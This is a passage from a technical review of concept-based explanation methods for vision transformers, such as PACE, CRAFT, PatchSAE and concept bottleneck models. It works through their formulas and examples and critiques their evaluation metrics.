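| a in both, as PACE's paper prints them | 0.65, 0.69, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| J·a in φ, none in γ | 0.92, 0.96, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| None in φ, J·a in γ | 1.00, 0.98, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With the printed updates, concept 2 ranks first in both summaries, so the disagreement disappears. The third version also removes the disagreement, but concept 1 ranks first in both.

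The third version follows from PACE's stated procedure. Each patch draws its concept once, so the term of L that links assignments to image weights contains no attention, and maximising it gives γ_k = α_k + Σ_j φ_jk. The fourth version would be correct if each virtual copy of a patch drew its own concept, and VALC's printed updates amount to this. PACE combines the φ of one model with the γ of the other. The resulting γ can still be a reasonable definition of an image weight, since it measures each concept's share of the class token's attention instead of its share of the picture, but it doesn't maximise L.

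The missing J has a much larger effect in a real image. When two concepts differ by 20 in squared distance from a patch, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1 if the patch has a count of 1, but only 1.05 to 1 if it has an attention weight of 1/197. The same embeddings would give a map that assigns each patch almost entirely to one concept in the first case, and almost evenly across concepts in the second.

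J also determines how strongly the prior affects the weights. If α_k were 0.5 for all 100 concepts, the prior would contribute 50 in total. Without J, the whole photograph would add at most 1, so no concept could have a weight above 3%. With J, a concept that filled the photograph could have a weight of about 80%. Wang and colleagues report sparse weights, so they must have used either the factor J or a much smaller prior.

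The label's influence also depends on J. The paper's theoretical analysis restricts the entries of η to between −1 and 1, so the label term can change the odds between two concepts at any patch by at most about 2% in a single update. That change is negligible when the odds are 22,000 to 1, but not when they are 1.05 to 1. Whether the predicted label shapes the patch maps therefore depends heavily on a factor that the printed formulas omit.

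A smaller discrepancy concerns the covariance. The Gaussian density includes the factor |Σ_k|^(−1/2), where the determinant |Σ_k| measures the concept's overall spread. Raising the density to the power w should raise this factor to the same power, but the printed update leaves it unchanged. In 768 dimensions, this factor alone would favor a concept that is 1% narrower in every direction by about 2,000 to 1, even at a patch with no attention. The printed formulas can't reliably show how the published results were produced, so anyone reproducing PACE would have to check them against the code.

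The paper lists J as 197 patches per image, but a 14 by 14 grid has only 196. The extra one appears to be the class token. It would make up only 0.5% of a plain average, but could count for far more in an attention-weighted sum. If 30% of the class token's attention went to itself, it would count as much as 59 patches do in the plain average. The image weights would then partly describe the class token's vector, which determines the label but doesn't correspond to any place in the photograph.

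### Colours and flowers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the three levels on a synthetic dataset called Color. Each image starts as a grid of 2 by 2 pixels. In one class the pixels are red, yellow or black, and in the other they are green, blue or black. Enlarging the grid to 224 by 224 pixels blends neighbouring colours gradually, and random noise adds some variation. The dataset has 1,000 images per class, 800 of them for training. The classifier is ViT-Base.

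At the dataset level, the top four concepts correspond to the four colours, judging by the three patches nearest to each centre. The classifier correctly labelled one test image that is mostly blue with some green. For this image, the image-level explanation gives high weights to the green and blue concepts, and the patch-level explanation links a blue patch to the blue concept and a green patch to the green one.

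The example shows that PACE can recover a known structure from a transformer's embeddings, but the test is easy because grouping the patches by average colour would probably give nearly the same four groups. The classifier only needs to tell red and yellow from green and blue to separate the classes. Finding four concepts therefore shows that the embeddings distinguish four colours, but not whether the decision uses four concepts or two.

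The second illustration uses Oxford 102 Flower, a collection of photographs of 102 classes of flower. The top four concepts differ in shape, texture and colour as well, and five patches represent each one. For a photograph of a purple pincushion flower, two concepts have high weights: green stems and leaves, and purple petals. A patch near the top belongs to the stems and leaves concept, and one in the middle belongs to the petals concept.

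This is a better test of a shared concept because the nearest patches come from photographs with different lighting and backgrounds. The high weight for green stems still measures only their presence, not their importance.

Both illustrations average the assignments over blocks of 2 by 2 patches, which turns the 14 by 14 grid into a 7 by 7 grid. Wang and colleagues do this only for display, to make the patches easier to see and to reduce noise. But averaging hides isolated errors. If one patch belongs entirely to the wrong concept and the other three in its block don't belong to it at all, the block shows that concept at only 0.25. A display at full resolution would be better for finding information that has leaked into a patch from elsewhere in the image.

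### What the information theorem guarantees

The theoretical case for PACE rests on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent, and never negative. Wang and colleagues prove this inequality:

L ≤ I(e; θ, φ) + I(ŷ; φ) + I(φ; φ′) + C

The three terms measure how much the explanation reveals about the embeddings, the predicted label, and the explanation of the altered copy. C is a constant. The paper concludes that maximising L is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three terms, and that this makes the explanations informative, faithful and stable.

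The conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality. Suppose L is 2 and the right-hand side is 10. Training could raise L to 5 while the right-hand side stayed at 10 or even fell to 6. The inequality forces the right-hand side up only if L would otherwise exceed it. The sum can also grow while some of its terms shrink. If terms of 4, 3 and 3 became 8, 2 and 1, the total would rise from 10 to 11, but the explanation would be less informative about the label and less stable.

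The inequality is weaker still for the label and the altered copy. L_f is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, while mutual information is never negative. The bound L_f ≤ I(ŷ; φ) therefore holds for every explanation, including one that assigns concepts at random. The proof restricts the entries of β to between 0 and 1, which keeps L_s from exceeding 1, so adding a constant of 1 to the right-hand side makes the bound on L_s hold for every explanation too.

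The bound on the embedding part is more informative. It is L_e ≤ I(e; θ, φ) − H(e), where H(e) is the entropy of the embeddings. This entropy is fixed because PACE doesn't change the classifier. Part of the gap between the two sides measures how poorly the assumed Gaussians fit the embeddings. If they fit well and the rest of the gap is also small, a high L_e is good evidence that the explanation preserves information about the embeddings. VALC's theorem contains only this term. However, a set of concepts that separated ten shades of water could preserve a lot of information about the embeddings and still reveal little about the species.

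Raising the label part, L_f, directly improves the linear model's prediction of the label, with or without a theorem. But training raises the sum of the three parts, which differ greatly in size. A linear model that guesses among 200 bird species has an L_f of about −5.3. In a photograph that fits its concepts well, the distance terms in L_e alone total about −75,000, since each of the 197 virtual patches contributes about −384. Improving those terms by 0.01% raises the sum more than going from guessing the label to predicting it with certainty. Without the factor J, the distance terms would total only about −384, and they would have to improve by 1.4% to match that gain in L_f.

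### The limitations that the paper states

Wang and colleagues name two limitations. PACE uses a fixed number of concepts, and it requires the classifier's hidden states and attention weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. They regard the second requirement as an advantage, because it allows PACE to interpret what happens inside a model and not only its outputs. Access makes this possible, but PACE reads the attention weights and embeddings without changing them, so it can't show which of them the label depends on.

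Wang and colleagues suggest that VALC could use the same count for every position in networks without attention. Giving every patch a count of 1 in PACE would remove the conflict between its two summaries of an image. The weights would be (α_k + J·φ̄_k) / (Σ_i α_i + J), which differ from the plain averages only because of the prior. These image-level weights would then measure how much of the photograph each concept covers, and would no longer depend on the class token's attention.

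## Other ways of linking the levels

PACE adjusts all three levels together. Most other methods fix the shared concepts first, then use simpler arithmetic to compute each image's concept weights and patch map. The choice of arithmetic determines whether the weights follow from the patch map, and whether either depends on the label.

### A concept bank for each class

CRAFT, the 2022 method of Fel and colleagues, links the levels by matrix factorisation. To explain the label "chain saw", it collects images that the classifier labelled "chain saw", including wrongly labelled ones, because correct examples alone could hide the classifier's biases. It takes random crops of these images, enlarges each one to full size and passes it through the network. In a convolutional network, it then averages the vectors at all positions, so each crop yields one vector. These vectors form the rows of a matrix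 A, and CRAFT solves

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

W holds the concept vectors, and Fel and colleagues call it the concept bank. U holds the amount of each concept in every crop. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Suppose three crops from albatross photographs each have a three-entry vector, and the bank contains the concepts sea (2, 0, 1) and feathers (0, 1, 1).

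| Crop | Vector | Amount of sea | Amount of feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Wing | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Edge of the wing over water | (2, 3, 4) | 1 | 3 |

The last row works because 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 4). We can compare amounts of different concepts only once we fix the lengths of the concept vectors, because doubling the sea vector and halving its amounts would give the same product. So the amounts 1 and 3 don't mean that this crop has three times as much feather as sea.

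To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that best rebuild the photograph's vector. A photograph with the vector (3, 1, 2.5) gets 1.5 of sea and 1 of feathers. These amounts have no location, so CRAFT also computes how a change in each pixel would affect each amount. It does this by differentiating through the factorisation, which lets any heatmap method use a concept's amount as its target instead of a class score. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT's maps linked the ground to a "dirt" concept and the astronaut's legs to "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

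Computing the amounts at every position would give a more direct patch map, but these might not agree with the image's amounts. Suppose an image has only two positions, with vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Using the same bank, the best amounts of sea and feathers are (0.80, 0) at the first position and (0.22, 0.89) at the second, which average (0.51, 0.44). The average vector, (1, 0, 1), has amounts of (0.56, 0.22), so the image's amount of feathers is half the average across its positions. The results differ because the best fit at the first position would use a negative amount of feathers, which the method doesn't allow. The two calculations agree when the bank rebuilds every vector exactly and its concepts are independent.

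Wang and colleagues rate CRAFT's multi-level structure as "partial", arguing that earlier methods lack concepts for the dataset, for patches or for both. The rating is fair to CRAFT as published, which fits a separate concept bank for each class and gives heatmaps rather than patch assignments. But Fel and colleagues treat the set of images as a choice, so it could be the whole dataset. One could also use the factorisation to compute the amount of each concept in every patch.

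The bigger obstacle in a vision transformer is that patch embeddings contain negative numbers, which CRAFT's factorisation can't represent. Semi-non-negative factorisation can, because it allows negative entries in the concept vectors, though not in the amounts of each concept. Applied to patches from all classes, it would provide shared concepts, the amount of each concept in each patch, and the average amounts for each image. It would still fail the formal definition in PACE's paper, which requires a mean and a covariance for each concept. That requirement reflects PACE's use of Gaussians more than what a reader needs from a three-level explanation.

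### Tracing a prediction through one concept at a time

CRAFT needs a separate calculation to measure importance. Concept relevance propagation, a method from 2023, starts from the class score instead. It extends an older heatmap method that divides the score among the features that produced it, divides each feature's share among the features of the previous layer, and continues back to the pixels. The basic rule is

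R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_n z_nj)·R_j

where R_j is the relevance of feature j, and z_ij is the amount that feature i in the previous layer contributed to it. Each feature passes on all of its relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what constant terms absorb.

At a chosen layer, the concept version sets the relevance of every feature to zero except for those that represent one concept, then continues backwards. The simplest concept is a single channel, which is the same entry of the internal vector at every position.

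In the finch example, the score of 0.86 consists of 0.80 from the red beak and 0.06 from grass. Tracing only the beak starts with its relevance of 0.80. If half of the beak's activation came from one patch and a quarter from each of two others, those patches get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. The grass map adds up to 0.06, and adding it to the beak map gives the ordinary heatmap, which adds up to 0.86. At the dataset level, the concept is the channel, which a person can interpret by looking at the images where it had the most relevance.

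Because every number is a share of the class score, this method measures importance at both the image and patch levels. However, the shares depend on the rule for dividing relevance. Suppose a feature with a value of 0.1 received 0.5 from one patch and −0.4 from another. The basic rule gives the patches 500% and −400% of the feature's relevance. Practical versions limit such extremes in different ways and produce different maps. A constant total also doesn't show that a map is right, because assigning the beak's entire 0.80 to a random patch would give the same total.

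Kim and colleagues criticise the method because it depends on a class score and often requires a predefined set of concepts, so it describes each class separately instead of the dataset as a whole. They also note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their own 2026 method traces a sparse-autoencoder feature back to the patches that activated it. It can start from a feature in any layer and doesn't need a class score. The resulting map shows what activated the concept but not how the concept affected the label.

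This backward pass can produce a patch map for class-token concepts, which otherwise have none. Kim and colleagues traced one class-token feature that seemed to respond to green images, and found that its activity came from green regions throughout the scene. Combining such a trace with a measure of importance could show how much a concept contributed to the label and which patches the concept came from.

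### Counting the patches where a feature is active

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, take a simpler route from patches to images. Their method, PatchSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on the class token and all 196 patch embeddings of CLIP's vision transformer, taken from layer 11 of 12. Leaving out constant offsets, the encoder turns an embedding e into a list of activations h, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding:

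h = ReLU(W_Eᵀe) and ê = W_Dᵀh

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h has 49,152 entries, 64 times as many as the embedding, and each entry has its own vector of 768 numbers in W_D. These vectors are the dataset-level concepts. Training minimises

‖ê − e‖² + λ·Σ_s h[s]

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and the second penalises activity, so that each patch uses only a few concepts. The second term also shrinks the estimated amounts. For a single concept with a vector of length 1, the best activation is the true amount minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a true amount of 1 becomes 0.9, and an amount of 0.08 becomes 0.

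PatchSAE counts a feature as active in a patch if its activation exceeds a small threshold τ. The other levels are sums:

- Patch j of image i: a_ij[s] = 1 if h_ij[s] > τ, and 0 otherwise
- Image i: a_i[s] = Σ_j a_ij[s]
- Class c: a_c[s] = Σ a_i[s] over the images in the class
- Dataset: a_D[s] = Σ a_i[s] over all images

For two pictures of hens in different styles, this gave a "hen" feature that was active on the bird in both, and features such as "yellow" and "net" that were active in only one. Another feature responded to the written word "MILK".

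These counts are easy to check, but they favour features that cover large areas. Suppose a feature is active in 60 patches of one close-up and in 3 patches of each of 20 other photographs. Its class count is 120, half of it from one image. Counting images instead of patches would give 21. A background that fills every photograph of a class can easily have a higher patch count than the small marking that identifies the class.

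Lim and colleagues tested whether the features with the highest class counts matter for CLIP's predictions. CLIP can label images without further training by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, and it labelled 68.25% of ImageNet photographs correctly among 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell to 64.82% when the rebuilt embeddings replaced the originals, and to 0.1% when all the features were turned off. Turning off the features with the highest counts for each class greatly reduced accuracy, but turning off random features, or those with the highest counts over the whole dataset, had little effect until many were turned off. Features therefore seem to matter when their counts are high in one class but not in the others.

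The same study has an example of importance changing while presence stays the same. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with a version adapted to new tasks by adding a few learned vectors to its inputs, leaving its weights unchanged. On half of the classes in a collection of flower photographs, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88%. On average, 10.8 features per class had high counts both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 newly reached a high count. The predicted labels of at least 32% of the photographs therefore changed, while the concepts that PatchSAE found in each class stayed nearly the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The exception was a set of satellite images, where 4.1 features per class newly reached a high count and 6.9 stayed high.

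Later work extends the links from patches and images to the label. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects sparse-autoencoder features across layers. Its autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for every patch, which makes the penalty on activity unnecessary. The method averages each feature's activation over all positions and estimates how strongly a feature u in one layer affects the class score through a feature d in the next:

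I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)·(∂d/∂u)·(u − u′)

Here m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation in the dataset. The formula multiplies u − u′ by the rate at which a change in u affects the score through d. The method starts from the features that matter most in the last layer and works backwards, keeping the strongest links.

To test the selected features, the study set all the others to their medians for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The selected features then recovered 94% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, averaged over different numbers of selected features. Random selections recovered 27% to 30%. The method can't assign concepts to patches, because averaging over positions removes the location of every concept. The study justifies the averaging by noting that many patches encode similar features,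 which we would also expect if information spreads between patches.

### Concepts of paintings and concepts of details

Counting or averaging patches assumes that an image is the sum of its parts, which is doubtful for a property such as artistic style. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models that accept images assign paintings and buildings to styles. In one example, a model labelled a crowded black-and-white engraving "Northern Renaissance". A concept learned from whole pictures retrieved similar pictures but didn't show which features they shared.

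Limpijankit and colleagues therefore learned two sets of concepts. They collected 2,500 images for each of two art datasets and 1,500 for an architecture dataset, and cut every image into a 4 by 4 grid. Each of the 16 pieces, which are much larger than the patches inside a vision transformer, went through the model as a separate image. For every image and every piece, they took the model's internal vector when the model began to name a style. They then used semi-non-negative factorisation to get 32 concepts for whole images and 128 for pieces. They counted a piece as containing a concept if the concept's amount was in the top 10% of nonzero amounts, which left two or three concepts per piece.

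They didn't add up the pieces' vectors because a small piece of a painting is visually simple, and its vector may lie in a different region of the model's internal space from the full painting's vector. The sum would describe 16 simple pictures and leave out the composition. CRAFT raises a similar concern because it learns its concepts from enlarged crops and then applies them to full images.

The link comes from co-occurrence across the dataset. For a whole-image concept c_f and a piece concept c_p, the score is

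PMI(c_f, c_p) = log [P(c_p | c_f) / P(c_p)]

P(c_p) is the share of all images in which at least one piece contains c_p, and P(c_p | c_f) is the same share among images with c_f. To explain a new painting, the method finds the painting's strongest whole-image concept and lists the piece concepts with the highest scores for that concept. For the engraving, these included dense crosshatching and distressed figures among monsters.

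Suppose a whole-image concept is active in 200 of 2,500 images:

| Piece concept | Share of all images | Share of the 200 images | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 60% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Crosshatching | 20% | 60% | 1.10 |
| Winged helmet | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.53 |

The formula ranks crosshatching above open sky, which makes sense because sky is common in all kinds of paintings. But it ranks the winged helmet highest, although the helmet appears in only 5 of the 200 images. An explanation based on this ranking would list a winged helmet for every painting with this whole-image concept and would be wrong for 97.5% of them.

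Limpijankit and colleagues acknowledge that their two-step method sometimes lists details that aren't in the painting, and the art historians in their study judged 17% of the listed concepts absent. The method already computes which concepts the painting's own pieces contain, so it could remove the others from the list, and the explanation would then describe the painting itself and not only similar ones.

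They also tested a link that skips the whole-image concepts. They trained a linear classifier to predict the model's choice of style from the piece concepts, then blurred the four pieces of each painting that this classifier associated most strongly with the style. This lowered the model's probability for the correct style more than blurring four random pieces did, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases. The piece concepts therefore contain information about what matters in the full painting, even though they come from running the model on each piece separately.

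### Classifiers that decide through concept maps

We can build a classifier that computes its label from concept maps, instead of searching for a link between the levels in an existing classifier. Part of the link then describes the computation exactly, but for a new classifier rather than the existing one.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two lists of phrases. On ImageNet, the whole-image list consists of the class names, and each class name has 20 attributes for patches. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits the whole image or a patch, and learned on/off switches determine which phrases count. The levels meet in one formula:

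Z_pl = Σ_h Z_h·Z_phl

Z_h is 1 if whole-image concept h is on, and Z_phl is 1 if patch p matches attribute l of that concept. The two are multiplied, so an attribute counts only if both are 1. If "Arctic fox" is on and "tabby cat" is off, a patch that matches white fur can count as evidence, but a patch that matches striped fur can't.

For each class, the patch level adds up the evidence within each patch and keeps the highest total. This makes the location of the evidence clear, but a hooked bill in one patch and a webbed foot in another can't count together toward the same class. The whole-image level makes its own prediction. The table shows accuracies with 16 patches per image. SUN is a dataset covering 717 kinds of scene.

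| Input to the prediction | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vectors for the patches, without concepts | 47.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Patch attributes, not linked to the whole image | 59.6% | 42.3% | 58.2% |
| Patch attributes, linked to the whole image | 73.2% | 57.1% | 78.5% |
| Whole-image concepts in the linked model | 79.5% | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The link improves the patch-level predictions by 14 to 20 points. The patches are the same in both versions, so much of the gain probably comes from the whole image, which rules out attributes of unlikely classes. On ImageNet, 27% of the class names stayed on for an average image, so the switches eliminate many of the alternatives without revealing the label. The similar accuracy across patch sizes on CUB supports this reading. Patch-level accuracy was 73.7% with 4 patches and 73.4% with 256, although a patch covering 1/256 of a photograph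 can rarely be enough to identify a bird.

The paper also compares the active attributes with those that people marked in each CUB photograph, dividing the number of attributes on both lists by the number on at least one. The score was 17.6% for the linked model and 10.4% for unlinked patches, so the link helps, but the two lists still differ greatly. The score also ignores location, so assigning "red beak" to the tail would not lower it.

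*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) does test localisation. Its method, SALF-CBM, turns an existing network into a classifier that works through concept maps:

1. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, which gives 370 concepts for CUB and 4,741 for ImageNet.
2. A red circle marks each of 49 places in every training image, one at a time, and CLIP scores how well each concept fits the marked image.
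3. A linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the network's internal vectors, which gives one 7 by 7 map per concept.
4. The method pools each map into a single number, and a linear classification layer predicts the label from those numbers.

A concept's contribution to a class is its pooled number times the class's weight for that concept. For the explanation, the method first standardises the pooled number using its mean and spread in the training images, so a concept with a positive weight can contribute negatively if the image contains less of it than average.

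If the pooling is a plain average, the link between levels is exact. The class score is a constant plus a sum over all concepts and all 49 places, where each term is the concept's weight times its map value at that place, divided by 49. Each place therefore has a definite share of the score, which can be computed without gradients or rules for dividing relevance.

When built on convolutional networks, SALF-CBM was roughly as accurate as the original networks. It reached 76.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original, and 76.2% on CUB, compared with 76.7%. With a sparse classification layer, which shortens explanations by setting most weights to zero, it reached 75.3% on ImageNet and 74.4% on CUB. Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the new classifier makes the same decisions as the original. Two classifiers that are each right about 76% of the time could disagree on up to 48% of the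 photographs if they made their mistakes on different ones.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested localisation on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the main object. For this test, they trained a special version of SALF-CBM whose concepts were phrases of the form "an image of a" followed by a class name. Its maps classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six heatmap methods. The average overlap with the true regions (intersection divided by union) was 58.3%, compared with 55.8%. One heatmap method had higher average precision, at 88.4% compared with 85.3%. The results show that the maps can locate a whole object, such as a goose, but the test did not measure whether they can locate its parts, such as the beak.

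A person can also edit the maps. In one case, SALF-CBM labelled a picture of a traffic light "parking meter", and its maps showed mostly sign-related concepts around the lights. Increasing the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. This shows which concepts the classifier was missing, but if the pooling is an average, the location of the edit doesn't affect the score, so adding the same amounts to an equally large region of sky would also have corrected the label.

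Cross-patch leakage can affect these maps too, and CLIP's scores add to the problem because CLIP processes the whole picture along with the red circle. With a vision transformer, SALF-CBM was slightly less accurate than the original model when it used only the patch embeddings, and about as accurate when it attached the class token to each one. The class token adds the same amount to a concept's map at every location because the layer that produces the maps is linear. Differences within a map therefore come from the patches, but part of the evidence for the label isn't tied to any location.

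CFM, a 2026 model by Wittenmayer and colleagues, aims to provide one set of localised concepts for many vision tasks instead of a new set for each classifier. It learns its concepts before naming them, whereas *Show and Tell* starts from names and trains the maps to fit. Wittenmayer and colleagues report better names than those in concept bottleneck models but say the names could still be improved. They also say that most existing tests of explanations can't be applied directly to concepts learned without labels, which makes it hard to compare CFM with models that start from a fixed list.

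### How far the levels depend on each other

The table compares the main approaches by what they compute at each level and how they connect an image to its patches.

| Approach | Shared concept | Number for an image | Patch or region | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Gaussian | Weight | Probability of each concept | Attention-weighted sum, fitted jointly |
| CRAFT | Vector in a class's concept bank | Amount in the reconstruction | Heatmap for each concept | Gradient of the amount |
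| Concept relevance propagation | Channel or group of features | Share of the class score | Part of that share | Division of relevance, layer by layer |
| PatchSAE | Decoder vector | Number of active patches | Activation | Count |
| Style study | Separate vectors for images and pieces | Strongest whole-image concept | Active piece concepts | Co-occurrence in the dataset |
| Coarse-to-fine model | Phrase | Class names that are on | Attributes that are on | Class names permit attributes |
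| SALF-CBM | Phrase and its class weights | Pooled value times weight | Value in a map | Pooling |

In PACE and the coarse-to-fine model, the image level also influences the patches. This helps with ambiguous patches, but it means the levels aren't independent evidence for each other. If the coarse-to-fine model assigns "Arctic fox" to an image and "white fur" to one of its patches, the "white fur" label doesn't fully confirm "Arctic fox", because "Arctic fox" helped determine whether "white fur" could be assigned to that patch.

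PatchSAE has no such step, since it computes its image counts only from the patches. Even so, when a "hen" feature is active in 60 patches, all 60 may show feathers, or only a few may show them and their information spread to the other patches in the 11 layers before the autoencoder.

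## Testing explanations against the classifier

The three levels of an explanation can agree with one another and still misdescribe the classifier. Researchers check for this by comparing the explanation with the classifier's output and reporting the result as a score. A good way to find out what such a score measures is to look for a useless explanation that would score just as well.

### PACE against five other methods

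Wang and colleagues tested PACE on ViT-Base with four datasets: their synthetic set Color (2 classes), the flower photographs (102), Stanford Cars (196), and CUB (200). They compared it with five other methods. SHAP divides a prediction among input features by their Shapley values. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Saliency is the plain gradient of a class score, and AGI combines gradients using adversarially altered images. CRAFT is the only one of the five that produces concepts. For each of the other four, they treated a list of 768 numbers per image as concept weights. PACE and CRAFT used 100 concepts each.

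The experiment has three measures, all computed from an image's weights θ:

- Linear faithfulness is the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's label from θ. The regression learns from the training images, and the score comes from the test images.
- Stability is ‖θ − θ′‖/‖θ‖, where θ′ belongs to a randomly altered copy of the image. Lower values are better.
- Sparsity is the share of weights below 0.1/K, which is a tenth of what each concept would get if all K were equal.

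Each cell of the table gives linear faithfulness, stability and sparsity, in that order.

| Method | Color | Flowers | Cars | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 / 4.39 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.92 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 1.21 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 1.55 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 2.02 / 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.54 / 1.50 / 0.59 | 0.06 / 1.54 / 0.54 | 0.02 / 1.45 / 0.52 | 0.03 / 1.80 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 1.57 / 0.55 |
| Saliency | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.01 | 0.57 / 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.43 / 0.00 |
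| AGI | 1.00 / 1.40 / 0.01 | 0.54 / 1.21 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 1.83 / 0.04 | 0.49 / 2.53 / 0.03 | 0.59 / 1.74 / 0.04 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 / 4.49 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.01 / 1.76 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 1.85 / 0.23 |
| PACE | 1.00 / 0.20 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.05 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.11 / 0.64 |

PACE has the best average on all three measures. In faithfulness, plain saliency ties with it on Color and Cars, so PACE's lead there over saliency comes entirely from the flowers and CUB. PACE also uses fewer numbers per image, 100 compared with saliency's 768.

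PACE's lead in average sparsity depends on the Color dataset. On the three photograph collections alone, PACE averages 0.53 and LIME 0.54. PACE also leaves a lot of concepts for a person to read. An average photograph has 37 concepts above the threshold on CUB, where PACE's sparsity is 0.63, and 51 on Cars, where it is 0.49.

PACE has an advantage in faithfulness and stability because its training objective rewards something close to both. The test apparently alters images the same way training does.

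Wang and colleagues consider a linear faithfulness of 0.50 very high for a dataset with about 200 classes. Guessing would give about 0.005, so the weights contain a lot of information about the label. But the weights can predict the label without describing how the classifier arrived at it. Suppose a classifier recognises albatrosses by their wings and ignores the water. Most albatross photographs show the sea, so the weight of "ocean background" would still help the regression predict the label.

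An explanation can have high linear faithfulness even if its numbers come from a different network than the classifier it is meant to explain. On CUB, the ViT-Base of Dorszewski and colleagues labelled 84% of the test photographs correctly, and a linear classifier that used DINOv2's class token identified the species correctly 91.3% of the time. If both figures refer to the same photographs, the two classifiers gave the same correct label to at least 75% of them. DINOv2's class token would therefore probably have a linear faithfulness of 0.75 or more as an explanation of that ViT-Base, compared with PACE's 0.56 for its own classifier.

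### An explanation that never changes

An explainer could ignore the image and always give concept 1 a weight of 1 and the other 99 concepts a weight of 0. An altered copy of an image would get the same weights as the original, so stability would be 0, the best possible score. Sparsity would be 0.99 because 99 of the 100 weights are zero, and this is higher than PACE's score on any of the four datasets. Only linear faithfulness would show the problem, because a regression on these constant weights can do no better than predict the most common label every time. That prediction would be right for about half the images in Color and about 0.5% of those in CUB.

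A more sensible stability test would compare the change in the explanation with the change in the classifier's internal vectors or class probabilities. Zero change in the explanation is also the wrong target, because the weight of "ocean background" should fall if the altered copy crops out the sea.

Adding an irrelevant concept with the same weight in every image also improves the stability score. Suppose two concepts have weights (0.6, 0.4) in an image and (0.4, 0.6) in its altered copy, which gives a stability of 0.39, where lower is better. If a third concept takes 90% of the weight in every image and the other two shrink to a tenth of their size, stability falls to 0.03, although the explanation distinguishes the same images as before.

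Newer work still uses measures of this kind. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a framework for auditing concept explanations, treats lower variance as a sign that an explanation is more reproducible, but the constant explainer also has low variance. The framework also measures attribution accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness, which could catch such a case. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that fidelity, the agreement between predictions made from the concepts and the original predictions, doesn't show whether the explanations are consistent. They therefore combine fidelity and consistency into a single score. This makes sense because a constant explanation is perfectly consistent but would have poor fidelity, though a single score can still hide which of the two is low.

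### The label inside the explanation

PACE receives the classifier's predicted label when it infers an image's concept weights, and the faithfulness test then predicts that label from those weights. Wang and colleagues allow any explainer to use the label as an input, so a useless explanation can pass all three of their tests.

Give concept 1 a weight of 0.98 in every image. Then assign each class its own pair of the remaining 99 concepts, and give both members of the predicted class's pair a weight of 0.01. There are 4,851 such pairs, more than enough for 200 species. The explanation is simply a code for the label, but its scores would be excellent:

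- Sparsity is 0.97, because only three weights are above the threshold of 0.001.
- Stability is at most about 0.02, even if altering the image changes the label every time.
- Linear faithfulness is 1.00, provided that the regression can use large enough coefficients to read the small weights.

These scores equal or beat PACE's on all four datasets.

PACE is unlikely to work like this. Under the bounds in its proof, the label shifts a patch's odds between two concepts by at most about 2% per update, enough to turn an even split into 50.5% to 49.5%.

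Repeated updates can enlarge the shift, because the image weights affect the patches in the next round. In an extreme case, all 197 patches count equally and fit two concepts equally well, and each concept has a prior of 0.5. The 2% can then compound to odds of about 2.8 to 1 after 50 rounds. Most real patches probably fit one concept much better than another, so the label would have little effect on their assignments. But the proof assumes the bounds, and the paper doesn't establish that training enforces them.

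Inferring the test images' weights without the label and repeating the regression would show directly how much of the 0.72 depends on the label. Another test is to supply a random label and check whether the regression recovers it. Wang and colleagues report neither test, so the label's contribution is unknown. The same doubt applies to saliency, which normally uses the gradient of the predicted class's score. The choice of class therefore affects all 768 numbers, which may partly explain the ties with PACE.

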